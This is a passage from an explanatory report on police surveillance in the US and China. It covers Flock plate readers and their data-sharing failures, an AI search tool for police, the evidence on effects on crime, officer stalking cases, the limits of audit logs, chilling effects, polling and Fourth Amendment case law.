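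The number of outside searches of a city's data can be misleading. WSB-TV reported that a Dunwoody resident obtained records showing that more than 17 million searches had included the city's data, 961,395 of them by Houston police. Dunwoody police replied that most came from nationwide searches for particular plates. A nationwide search by one officer in Houston appears in the logs of every town that shares nationally, so adding up those logs would count it thousands of times. Dunwoody's total is a good measure of how many searches could have returned a local driver's movements, whether or not they did.

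Sharing settings have also failed. Pflugerville, Texas, had authorised 83 agencies to search its cameras, but 459 outside agencies searched them 1.6 million times in six months, Tech Brew reports. The city's own police made 5,078 searches in that time. A city spokesperson blamed a bug that had exposed the records to national searches, and said Flock's monthly reports had listed only authorised users. The usual safeguard of reviewing those reports would not have revealed the problem.

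In one California city, someone enabled statewide searches on 29 of 30 cameras without the police knowing. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). The police chief turned off all the cameras when he found out.

In Washington state, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights found three ways for immigration authorities to get information from local cameras. At least eight agencies had shared their records directly with the US Border Patrol. At least ten other police departments had not explicitly authorised the Border Patrol, but its searches appeared in their logs. Local officers also sometimes ran searches for federal agents, and changing the sharing settings could not prevent this. The researchers could not establish whether the Border Patrol had reached the ten departments'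 records through a national setting the departments had turned on or through special access that Flock had given it. Flock has since put federal users in a separate category and excluded them from statewide and national searches.

Even a department that shares its data with nobody has reason to read its contract. Stanley reports that Flock's default agreement lets the company disclose an agency's data "for investigative purposes". Boston police negotiated different terms.

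### Searching for behaviour with OS Investigate

Flock has also developed OS Investigate, previously called Nightshift, an AI tool for searching across police databases. WIRED's Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron reconstructed it in August 2026 from files that Flock's login pages had exposed. According to *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), the tool can connect plate readings with case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Starting from a plate, it can add names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

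Officers using Flock's AI tool type requests in ordinary language or edit one of 69 prewritten prompts, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. WIRED counted 19 prompts that look for patterns and 14 that need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a time period and a behaviour, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that match.

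One prompt is meant to find possible witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Most will probably belong to residents, whom an officer could also find by knocking on doors. Another finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. This might pick out a group of shoplifters, but plenty of people visit three shops in a weekend. If 1 percent of 100,000 local cars match, the officer gets 1,000 results. A third prompt starts from arrest records rather than a new crime. It is used to map the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

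The tool filters out buses, large trucks, trailers and vans owned by businesses, according to Gizmodo. This should remove many coincidental matches, since delivery vans visit a lot of places. The filter doesn't remove the private commuters from the earlier calculation, and the tool would miss a burglar who drove a company van.

The files showed the prompts, search forms and intended steps, but not the AI model's underlying instructions or any checks on Flock's servers. WIRED's reporters could not use the tool themselves. The reconstruction is good evidence of what Flock was designing, but not of how accurate the results are or whether the servers would block some requests. For example, the form has a field for the officer's reason but doesn't seem to require any particular detail, and outsiders cannot check whether Flock's servers would reject a reason such as "investigation".

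Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that Flock said it was still testing OS Investigate with some police agencies and that current capabilities "may not reflect" the final product. Flock also called the tool separate from its plate readers and meant for information that agencies can already access. That is a reasonable description of the products, but the searches by movement depend on the plate readers' records. Access to ten databases one at a time is also different from a tool that joins them in one request.

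Police opinions varied. Noel Pichardo, a former officer who reviewed the prompts for WIRED, said the tool "sounds completely insane". A serving officer was "slightly uncomfortable" with the search for witnesses but thought police should use every tool available. A useful trial would run the prompts on solved cases and count how often the right person appeared in the results and how many innocent people appeared with them.

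### Crime centres and Palantir's map

Many American police departments now combine their live feeds in a real-time crime centre, a room where staff watch several systems during an incident. Flock's product for this, FlockOS, shows plate readings, video and audio on one dashboard, and a related product adds the sound, location and transcript of emergency calls, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*.

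Suppose someone calls to report a robbery by a man who left in a grey pickup. The operator sees the caller's location on a map, opens the nearest cameras and searches recent plate readings for grey pickups. If one fits, the operator can set an alert for its plate and tell officers where it last passed a camera. The Baltimore analysts followed much the same process, but the software joins the records in seconds. A mistake can spread just as quickly, because if the operator picks the wrong pickup, every later alert will be about the wrong driver.

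Dunwoody has one of these centres. The city's Flock page lists 424 plate readers and other cameras, along with gunshot detection and live video. The connected cameras included some in a playground and a children's gymnastics room. The public learned of these after Flock's sales staff had opened them to demonstrate the product to other police departments, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. A crime centre can therefore cover far more than streets, depending on which owners agree to connect their cameras.

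Flock, Axon and Motorola all want to become "operating systems" for police departments, according to ACLU (2026). A department that keeps its calls, cameras and case files with one company will probably find it hard to leave.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported on ELITE, an address-based tool that the data analysis company Palantir supplies to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a confidence score for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. 404 Media found that ICE was using the map for reverse searches by location, looking for places where many possible targets might live.

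The address score, like a face recognition score, cannot be read as a probability unless somebody has checked it against real results, and ICE has not published such a check. Even if a score of 80 out of 100 did mean that an address was right eight times in ten, agents who visited 50 such addresses would go to about ten wrong ones, and the people living there would suffer most from the errors.

### Hong Kong and Xinjiang

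Hong Kong's police announced in November 2026 that they would add facial recognition to the city's camera network to track suspects. They aim to have 60,000 cameras by 2028 and also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. A search will require an inspector's approval, and police will keep data for up to 180 days, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), which summarises local news reports.

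If the limit applies to all footage, a full network of 60,000 cameras could hold 180 days of video from each, or 10.8 million camera-days. That is enough to reconstruct months of a person's past movements once they become a suspect. Requiring an inspector's approval should discourage casual searches, but inspectors are police officers, so the force is checking itself. How well the rule works will depend on how often inspectors refuse requests and whether anyone outside the police can see those requests.

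The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a policing system in Xinjiang, also picks out people for investigation automatically. Xinjiang is a region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch described the platform in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), after obtaining a copy of the phone app that officials used to submit reports to it. The platform collects information from cameras, checkpoints, Wi-Fi receivers and officials' home visits, and tracks people by their phones, identity cards and vehicles.

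The system flags behavior it classifies as abnormal, such as using someone else's phone, using an unusual amount of electricity or leaving one's registered area without police permission. It then sends an official to investigate. Most of these acts are legal and have ordinary explanations; for example, a household might use more electricity because it bought a heater.

Human Rights Watch had much the same limitation as WIRED with OS Investigate, because it could examine the app but not the central servers that flagged people. Leaked government documents fill part of that gap. One bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, covers a week in June 2017 when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and criminally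 detained another 706. About two thirds of the people flagged were therefore detained. Human review did little to protect them, and the officials were probably working as the government intended.

Newer reporting covers the platform's suppliers more than how it runs today. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Landasoft, a Chinese company that once sold IBM's i2 police analysis software, copied the software and based a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang on it. IBM said it ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014. The Financial Times reporting described earlier shows that Chinese police can now search video by typing a description, which the 2017 app did not offer. That reporting doesn't establish whether Xinjiang's platform uses this kind of search or still flags people by the same rules.

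## Effects on crime, police misuse and public protest

To measure whether a surveillance system prevents crime, researchers have to compare places that got it with similar places that didn't. The number of people police detain or arrest with the system doesn't measure this. The Metropolitan Police's arrests from live facial recognition show that the cameras find wanted people, but officers might have found some of them anyway, and nobody knows what crimes the others would have gone on to commit.

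### Ordinary cameras

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades. Each compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in the area with cameras and in a similar area without them. For example, if offences fall from 100 to 80 in the area with cameras and from 100 to 92 in the other, the area with cameras has 13 percent less crime than if it had followed the other area's trend (80/92 is about 87 percent).

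The evaluations in the review found an average reduction in crime of 13 percent. The reduction was largest in car parks, at 37 percent, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Few of the evaluations placed cameras at random, so the areas with cameras may have differed from the others in ways that also affected crime. Nearly all of the cameras predate software that can analyse video, so the review is better evidence about the effect of filming people than about the effect of making the footage searchable.

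Cameras that someone actively watched had larger effects than those that only recorded. In a randomised trial that Piza and colleagues published in 2015, Newark police added a camera operator in some areas and reserved two patrol cars to respond to what the operator saw. Violent crime was 40 to 48 percent lower there than in the comparison areas, depending on the measure. Software could watch the cameras cheaply, but police would still need to provide the patrol cars, and the trial didn't test the effects of the operator and the cars separately.

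### Plate readers and car theft

Early experiments tested license plate readers on patrol cars. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) describes one, and researchers at George Mason University ran another. Later studies mostly looked at fixed cameras. The descriptions below come from City Journal, where criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams discuss their own study, and from *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critical review by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank.

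| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | Random assignment of patrols | No detectable effect on car theft | Readers on patrol cars, over a decade old |
| Arizona, 2012 | Random assignment of patrols | More recovered cars and arrests, no fall in theft | Same |
| Buffalo, 2017 | Before and after roadblocks with readers | Violent crime fell on a simple count, rose after seasonal adjustment | Result depends on the method |
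| Charlotte, 2019 | Areas with more and fewer fixed cameras | Apparent gains in solving cases could be chance | Crime centre and other cameras running too |
| Atlantic City, 2025 | Before and after, no comparison city | Fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes | Another crime programme began the same month |
| Mourtgos and Adams, 2026 | 216 agencies with fixed cameras, about 1,800 without | 11% fewer car thefts in the first year | Agencies chose whether and when to buy |

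Works in Progress' *A cop's case for Flock* reports that in Atlantic City monthly car thefts fell by 20 percent and fatal shootings by almost 40 percent. But most kinds of crime were falling nationally at the time, and without a comparison city there is no way to know how much of the drop was local, let alone how much the cameras caused.

Mourtgos and Adams have the best evidence so far. They compared car thefts in each agency's jurisdiction after the month it switched on its first camera with those in the jurisdictions of similar-sized agencies. Other property crime didn't fall as much, which makes a general improvement in those towns a less likely explanation. Flock Safety supplied the installation dates and says it didn't fund or influence the study.

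The study also found that the share of car thefts police solved rose by about 16 percent. That sounds like a lot, but American police solve only 8.2 percent of reported car thefts, so the new figure would be 9.5 percent. Applied to a place with 1,000 car thefts a year, the two results look like this:

- Without readers: 1,000 thefts, of which police solve 82.
- With readers: 890 thefts, of which police solve about 85.

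If both estimates are right, the cameras prevent 110 thefts and help police solve three more. Almost all of the benefit then comes from deterrence, which is odd because a thief's chance of getting caught is still under one in ten. Perhaps thieves overestimate what the cameras can do, or arrests take a few prolific thieves off the street.

The cameras may have reduced car theft by less than 11 percent. A town may buy cameras after a bad year for car theft, and thefts often fall after a bad year anyway. Thieves may also have moved to towns without cameras. If some of those towns were in the comparison group, the move would count twice, as a fall in one place and a rise in the other. The improvement in solving cases began before the cameras were installed. Mourtgos and Adams attribute this to departments buying cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, which could also explain some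 of the 11 percent fall.

Police didn't recover a larger share of stolen cars, but they recovered them about six hours sooner. The study didn't examine the cameras' use against violent crime, which is the use their supporters describe most often.

### Facial recognition and crime centres

Evidence on facial recognition is more limited. Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020, before and after police adopted face searches. They found lower rates of violent crime and homicide afterwards, without larger racial disparities in arrests for violence. A 2022 paper by some of the same researchers had linked the technology to larger racial disparities in arrests.

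The main weakness of the 2024 study is that it relies on adoption dates, which are a poor measure of use. One department may run ten searches a year and another ten thousand. Cities that buy face search software also often buy other technology around the same time, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate. The study covers searches from photographs, so it is also weak evidence about live cameras in crowds.

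Arietti (2024) studied crime centres, the rooms where staff watch several systems at once, by using the fact that Chicago opened them in different police districts at different times. Districts with a centre solved about 5 percent more violent crime and 12 percent more property crime than expected without one. These are relative increases, like the 16 percent for car theft. The centres also brought extra analysts and other equipment, so nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the people. RAND's evaluation of the Baltimore planes had the same difficulty. Arietti measured cases solved, which can rise without any fall in crime.

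### How vendors count solved crimes

Flock has claimed that its license plate readers are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime" in the United States. According to Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, the company surveyed its own customers between April and June 2023 and combined their answers with FBI data. 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* found that Flock employees did the study with oversight from two academics, one of whom later questioned its methods.

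Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock* makes a newer claim, that about one in five cases police resolve in communities with Flock "involved" its technology. This figure is also based on a survey of customers. The company weights each agency's answer by the number of crimes the agency solved. For example, if a department that solved 5,000 cases answers 10 percent and one that solved 100 answers 40 percent, their answers count as 500 and 40 cases. The total is 540 out of 5,100, or about 11 percent, while a plain average would be 25 percent.

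The weighting is sensible, but it can't correct the answers, and satisfied customers may be more likely to reply. A case can also involve a plate reader without depending on it, for example if a detective looks up the car of a suspect a witness has already named. To claim that the cameras solved a fifth of cases, Flock would need to estimate how many would have gone unsolved without them, as Mourtgos and Adams tried to do for car theft.

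### Officers who tracked partners

A small-town police chief used Flock, a network of license plate cameras, to look up the license plates of his former girlfriend, a Georgia woman, and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, many times between midnight and 4 a.m. He kept texting the woman about where she had just been, and she bought a hidden-camera detector and had a mechanic check her car for trackers. Police arrested him on stalking charges in November 2025, and he died before a trial.

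The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) tells her story and others. The newspaper reviewed police and court records and found that authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers, including 46 accused of misusing Flock's. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on partners, former partners, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. A Kansas lieutenant used the readers to find the day care centre his ex-wife had kept secret from him. A California jury convicted a former deputy who had tracked his former fiancée, and he received six years in prison. A Wisconsin officer, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic.

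*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is a longer list from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing cities over the readers. It had 197 incidents, covering cases up to September 2026. This total isn't comparable with the Post's, because it includes misread plates, wrongful stops and cameras that nobody could account for. It also includes officers who searched for themselves or their own cars, which broke the rules but is much less serious than stalking. In the most extreme allegation, an officer in Lufkin, Texas, is accused of running over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. A grand jury indicted him on 100 counts.

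Many of the entries date from July to September 2026. Some departments had just begun checking their logs, and reporters were requesting the records, so the cluster is probably due more to detection than to a sudden rise in misuse.

### A search after an abortion

Some disputed searches were official police work, rather than misuse by a single officer in breach of department rules. In 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched data from 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had taken abortion medication. The sheriff said her family feared she might bleed to death and that the search was about her safety. Flock called media accounts of the search misleading.

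Records later obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, contradict much of this. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus" and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging the woman. The Record reports that the investigation began two weeks after the abortion, which makes it hard to believe there was an emergency. The man who had called the deputies now faces domestic violence charges, according to the Dallas Observer. The newspaper also quotes Flock's reply that no one charged the woman and that she was never under criminal investigation. The records are consistent with the first claim but very hard to reconcile with the second.

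### Searches for immigration authorities

ICE didn't need its own Flock contract to use the cameras, because it could ask local police to run searches. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that logs from Danville, Illinois, included more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". Some of the searches may not have concerned immigration, since a federal request can also be about drugs or a missing child.

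In *Flock Favors*, S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, found similar searches by several police departments in the state, including some for drivers not suspected of any crime. The group also suspects that officers hid other immigration searches behind generic labels. If so, the searches explicitly labeled as immigration-related undercount the total by an unknown amount.

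Some federal access also came from system settings. Kaste (2025), in *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data*, reported on federal searches in states that restrict such cooperation. Flock blamed a "miscommunication on implementation" and said it had fixed the setting. Plate readers can also produce alerts without a search. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes a list of wanted plates that targets immigrants for ICE and that agencies across the country load into their readers. These alerts don't require anyone to type a reason, so a log of searches would probably not reveal them.

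### The 1,200 loitering searches

Officers who search Flock's data must choose a category of offence, and one option is "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". Biddle (2026), in *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, found more than 1,200 searches with this label in the logs of Plano, a small town in Illinois. One of these searches, by police in Norcross, Georgia, covered 6,098 camera networks. Corvin (2026) reported the story for Cybernews the next day in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, but the subheading mistakenly referred to 1,200 cameras instead of 1,200 searches.

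The label combines three offences, so nobody can tell how many searches were about loitering rather than, say, a missing teenager out after curfew. Like Dunwoody's log, Plano's includes nationwide searches, so it may contain a large share of those with this label, though it would miss the local ones. Biddle is therefore wrong to conclude that the searches must be a tiny fraction of the national total because they come from one town's logs. Whatever the total, a search of thousands of camera networks is a lot of surveillance for such minor offences. Flock didn't respond to Biddle's request for comment.

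### What audit logs catch and miss

Flock logs the user, time, plate and stated reason for each search, so reviewers can spot someone who looks up the same plate every night. The logs are also strong evidence in a misuse case, because an accused officer can't easily deny the searches.

A log can't establish why someone searched. The Wisconsin officer in the abortion clinic case labelled his searches "welfare" checks. An officer in Joplin, Missouri, made 542 "test" searches in ten months to follow his wife's car and another vehicle, according to The Drive's *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People*. An officer can also ask a colleague to run the plate. The Institute for Justice lists a Georgia deputy who resigned after doing so.

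Such searches are hard to identify when officers enter vague reasons. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. Mourtgos and Adams describe a Missouri city where officers gave a one-word reason for 85 percent of searches and linked fewer than 3 percent to a criminal case.

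The number of searches makes them hard to review. Norfolk's total comes to about 315 a day, so a supervisor who spent one minute on each would need more than five hours daily, even without checking any case files. Many departments haven't tried to review their searches. California's state auditor examined four agencies in 2020 and found that none had ever audited a search.

Some of the police responsible for catching misuse have been accused of it themselves. The Georgia chief ran the department that should have caught him. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate readers. He had allegedly logged 20 of his own searches as "test" or "training".

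Outsiders have found some cases that departments missed. The website Have I Been Flocked? collects logs that governments have released, and anyone can check a plate against 243 million searches. Campaigners used it to reconstruct the Joplin officer's searches. In a Wisconsin case, the misconduct came out only after the victims looked up their own plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. But few governments make the logs easy to get, and many redact them. Leon County, Florida, quoted $260,000 to release its logs, Crow's Nest reported in November 2026.

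### Why known cases give no rate

Flock has about 140,000 active users, so the Post's 46 Flock cases, which include only people who were caught, amount to about one user in 3,000. Flock also says that officers who misuse its technology are a small share of its users. If departments catch one misuser in ten, the real figure is one in 300, and if they catch one in a hundred, it is one in 30. Nobody knows what share they catch. The user count is also the wrong denominator, because the cases span several years and the count covers a single point in time.

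Evidence from older databases suggests that the true share could be much higher than one in 3,000. In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor reviewed queries by the state's 11,000 law enforcement database users and found patterns that suggested misuse by more than half of them, though some will have had good reasons for their queries. The Associated Press counted only about 325 people nationwide who lost their jobs or were suspended for database misuse over three years. The figures differ so much mainly because the auditor looked at all users' queries, while the AP counted punishments.

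To estimate how often police misuse plate readers, an outside auditor would need to compare a random sample of searches with case files and interview the officer behind each search that matched no file. A few hundred searches would be enough for a rough figure.

### Flock's changes

A week after the Post's investigation, Flock announced that officers would have to enter a case number for every search and that software would automatically review all searches for abnormal activity. Both had been optional, and only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers had used the review, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The company also promised a shorter default retention period of seven days and a way for agencies to limit sharing by type of investigation, so that they could, for example, allow searches for violent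 crime but not for immigration enforcement.

Requiring a case number is probably the most useful change. An officer can still make one up or borrow one, but a false number is much easier to disprove than "inv". The requirement helps only if somebody checks the numbers against real cases. Shorter retention limits how far back a first search can reach, but it would do less against stalking than it might seem, because someone who searches several times a week, as the Georgia chief did, can keep his own record.

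Flock's automatic review is hard to judge. One Georgia department fired five officers after the review flagged them, so it does catch some people, but Flock won't disclose the criteria, arguing that doing so would help officers avoid detection. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" and said the review shouldn't replace human audits until there is evidence that it works. Flock could provide such evidence by adding fake examples of misuse to old logs and publishing how many the software finds.

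Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, argues that the known cases show the system works, because its logs exposed the officers. He is partly right, because a stalker who used an unlogged tool might never have been caught. But in the Joplin and Wisconsin cases, campaigners and victims exposed the officers, using logs that most towns don't publish.

### The chilling-effect argument

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences of being watched. For this to happen, they have to know or suspect that they are under surveillance, believe it could harm them, and find the risk large enough to change their plans. Nobody has to be watching at the time. Eva Galperin of EFF made the same point about stalkers, telling the Post that victims "just have to believe that at any moment you could be".

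The argument can fail at any of these steps. Many people don't know what a surveillance device on a pole does, and others know and don't care. A determined protester may go anyway, and may even be angrier because of the surveillance.

Surveys offer some evidence that facial recognition deters people from attending public events. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, surveyed over 1,000 Londoners, and 38 percent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events with live facial recognition. Such answers often predict behaviour poorly, especially when the question itself draws people's attention to the cameras.

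Better-designed studies mostly concern the internet. Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants, chosen at random, that the government might be monitoring them online, then showed all of them an invented news post about American air strikes. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, those who got the reminder were less willing to express an opinion they believed was unpopular. The sample was small and participants risked nothing by speaking. Penney (2016) looked at real behaviour and found that monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell from about 3.0 million to 2.2 million in the two months after Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance. A drop of more than a quarter at that moment is hard to attribute to chance, though interest in a subject can fade for other reasons.

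*"I started seeing shadows everywhere"* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with activists and others in Zimbabwe, where the danger is greater. People described censoring themselves, avoiding contacts and losing trust in colleagues. The researchers chose people likely to be targets, so the interviews can't establish how common these effects are. Interviewees worried about phones and informers as well as cameras.

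Together, these studies make it likely that surveillance deters some lawful conduct. They don't show how much of this deterrence is due to cameras, or whether better software makes it stronger.

### "AI-tocracy" and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman tried to measure the effect of facial recognition on protest. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

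It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because governments buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which local officials don't control. People protest more in good weather. If facial recognition suppresses protest, good weather should increase protests less where the government has bought a lot of the technology.

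Suppose, as a made-up example, that good weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in places with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in places with a lot. The technology would then have prevented three of the four extra protests. The real data followed this pattern, which remained after the researchers accounted for differences such as local wealth.

The weather is effectively random, but the amount of facial recognition isn't, and places that bought more may also have hired more police or censored more. Either could weaken the link between sunshine and protest. The unrest data comes from news reports, so tighter censorship would also look like less protest. It is also unclear from the result whether people stayed home out of fear or police had already detained the organisers. The result is good evidence that the controls worked as a whole, but weaker evidence that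 facial recognition itself worked.

### Police interest in protesters and Flock's opponents

American police have used plate readers around protests too. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) analysed ten months of nationwide search logs and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests. Some of these may have concerned vandalism or assaults. The logs document surveillance but can't show whether anyone stayed away from a protest because of it.

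In July 2026 the Orange County Intelligence Assessment Center, a fusion centre where government agencies share intelligence, drew California police's attention to people who object to the cameras. In a bulletin, it told police that council meetings about Flock "may be viewed by extremists as a desirable target" and asked them to look for suspicious activity such as "excessive clothing", loitering and "unusual questions or behavior". Koebler (2026) obtained the bulletin through a public records request and reported on it in *Cops Warned to Look for ‘Suspicious Behavior’ From People Opposing Flock*.

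The same bulletin acknowledged that there were no specific, credible threats and no public information about extremist involvement. It listed a large turnout, media presence and online posts about the meeting among the safety risks. Some of its advice is ordinary planning, since overcrowding is a real problem. But most of the listed risks are normal features of a well-attended public meeting, and unusual questions are not much of a warning sign when the meeting is held for residents to ask questions.

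Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026) quotes the centre's defence that it recognises the right to assemble and reports on protected activities only to keep demonstrators and the public safe. There is no report of police acting on the bulletin at any meeting. It is also unknown whether the bulletin deterred anyone from attending, though it could hardly have done so before it became public in October.

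### What people say in polls

Support for police facial recognition depends heavily on what people are asked. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults whether its widespread use by police would be a good or bad idea for society. Forty-six percent said good, 27 percent said bad and the rest weren't sure. In the same survey, 57 percent expected it to leave crime rates about the same.

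The Metropolitan Police cites a survey by the London mayor's office in which about 85 percent of respondents supported live facial recognition. The question covered its use to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. It left out much that a sceptic would want to know, such as that the cameras scan everyone else too and that police use watchlists to check on people who are complying with court conditions.

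Face Int, a company that sells what it calls privacy-first facial verification, paid for a 2026 Opinium poll of Londoners. The company has an interest in showing that people worry about its competitors, but 70 percent of respondents still supported some police use, according to *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026). More than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, 72 percent wanted the public to have a say, and two thirds worried that errors could lead to arrests of innocent people. Jaffer doesn't give the exact questions, so small differences between the results mean little.

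The two London polls are compatible, since most people want the police to find violent offenders and most also want limits on how they do it. A campaigner quoted in the same article said that the "vast majority" oppose what the police are doing, but the 70 percent figure doesn't support that. A November 2026 ballot in League City, Texas, tested public opinion on plate readers more directly, and voters rejected Flock's cameras.

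## Limits in United States law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. In a criminal investigation, police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. This requirement applies only if what the police did counts as a "search". Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether they intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. An officer who watches someone walk down a street has not searched them, because anybody there could have done the same. Courts find it much harder to decide whether police conduct a search when they use cameras that record everyone on the street and let them look up any of those people a month later.

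### From a beeper to phone records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used it to follow the car carrying the drum from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a car on a public road is in plain view. It added that "dragnet type" surveillance might be different. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search.

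In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had physically trespassed on the car. In separate opinions, five justices also thought that tracking a driver for that long invaded his privacy, even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following a car for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip.

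*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phones. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's mast records without a warrant, and the Court held 5–4 that getting seven days or more of these records was a search. The majority noted that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records cover everyone, so police don't have to choose a suspect in advance. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a bank or phone company. The majority refused to apply it because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. It didn't decide whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

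In 2021 the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states ruled, by eight votes to seven, that it was unconstitutional for Baltimore police to use images from surveillance planes without a warrant. The images showed people only as dots, and the planes didn't fly at night, but the majority found that police could still identify people from where the dots went and what street cameras showed. The planes recorded only outdoor movements, so the decision is a closer precedent for plate readers than *Carpenter* is.

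### Two hours of location history

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a geofence request made after the Virginia credit union robbery. Google had responded by giving police two hours of movements for nine phones. Six justices agreed on 29 June that this was a search. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, or 720 times a day, while Carpenter's mast records averaged 101 times a day. It was usually accurate to within 20 metres and could indicate which floor someone was on.

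The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Justice Elena Kagan answered in the majority opinion that a single visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be very private. She said the amount of information doesn't matter, because an officer who opens someone's front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She added that police choose which two hours they want after the event, from a record of everything. And if requests for six hours of data were unrestricted, she argued, an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

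People also did not lose protection by turning Location History on. Google prompted them repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result on different grounds, considering the data Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it. He thought the majority's privacy test couldn't explain why following someone digitally for two hours is a search when an officer following them for two hours isn't.

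Alito and Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought no search occurred, because the data covered a short period, was mostly about public places and was voluntarily shared. Alito pointed out that bank and card records can be as revealing as location data, yet police don't need a warrant for them. That is inconsistent, but it could equally be a reason to protect bank records. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's dissent only on the point that the Court shouldn't have decided the case.

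The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Two of the six justices, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least its later stages were invalid, because the officers rather than the judge chose whose movements and names to get. The officers had first asked for the movements and names of all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, since courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in reasonable reliance on a warrant, even if it was defective.

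The ruling's direct effect on geofence requests is also limited. Google received more than 11,000 of them in 2020, but says it has been unable to answer them since July 2025, when it moved Location History onto users' devices. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants. Police may still get location data without a warrant in an emergency.

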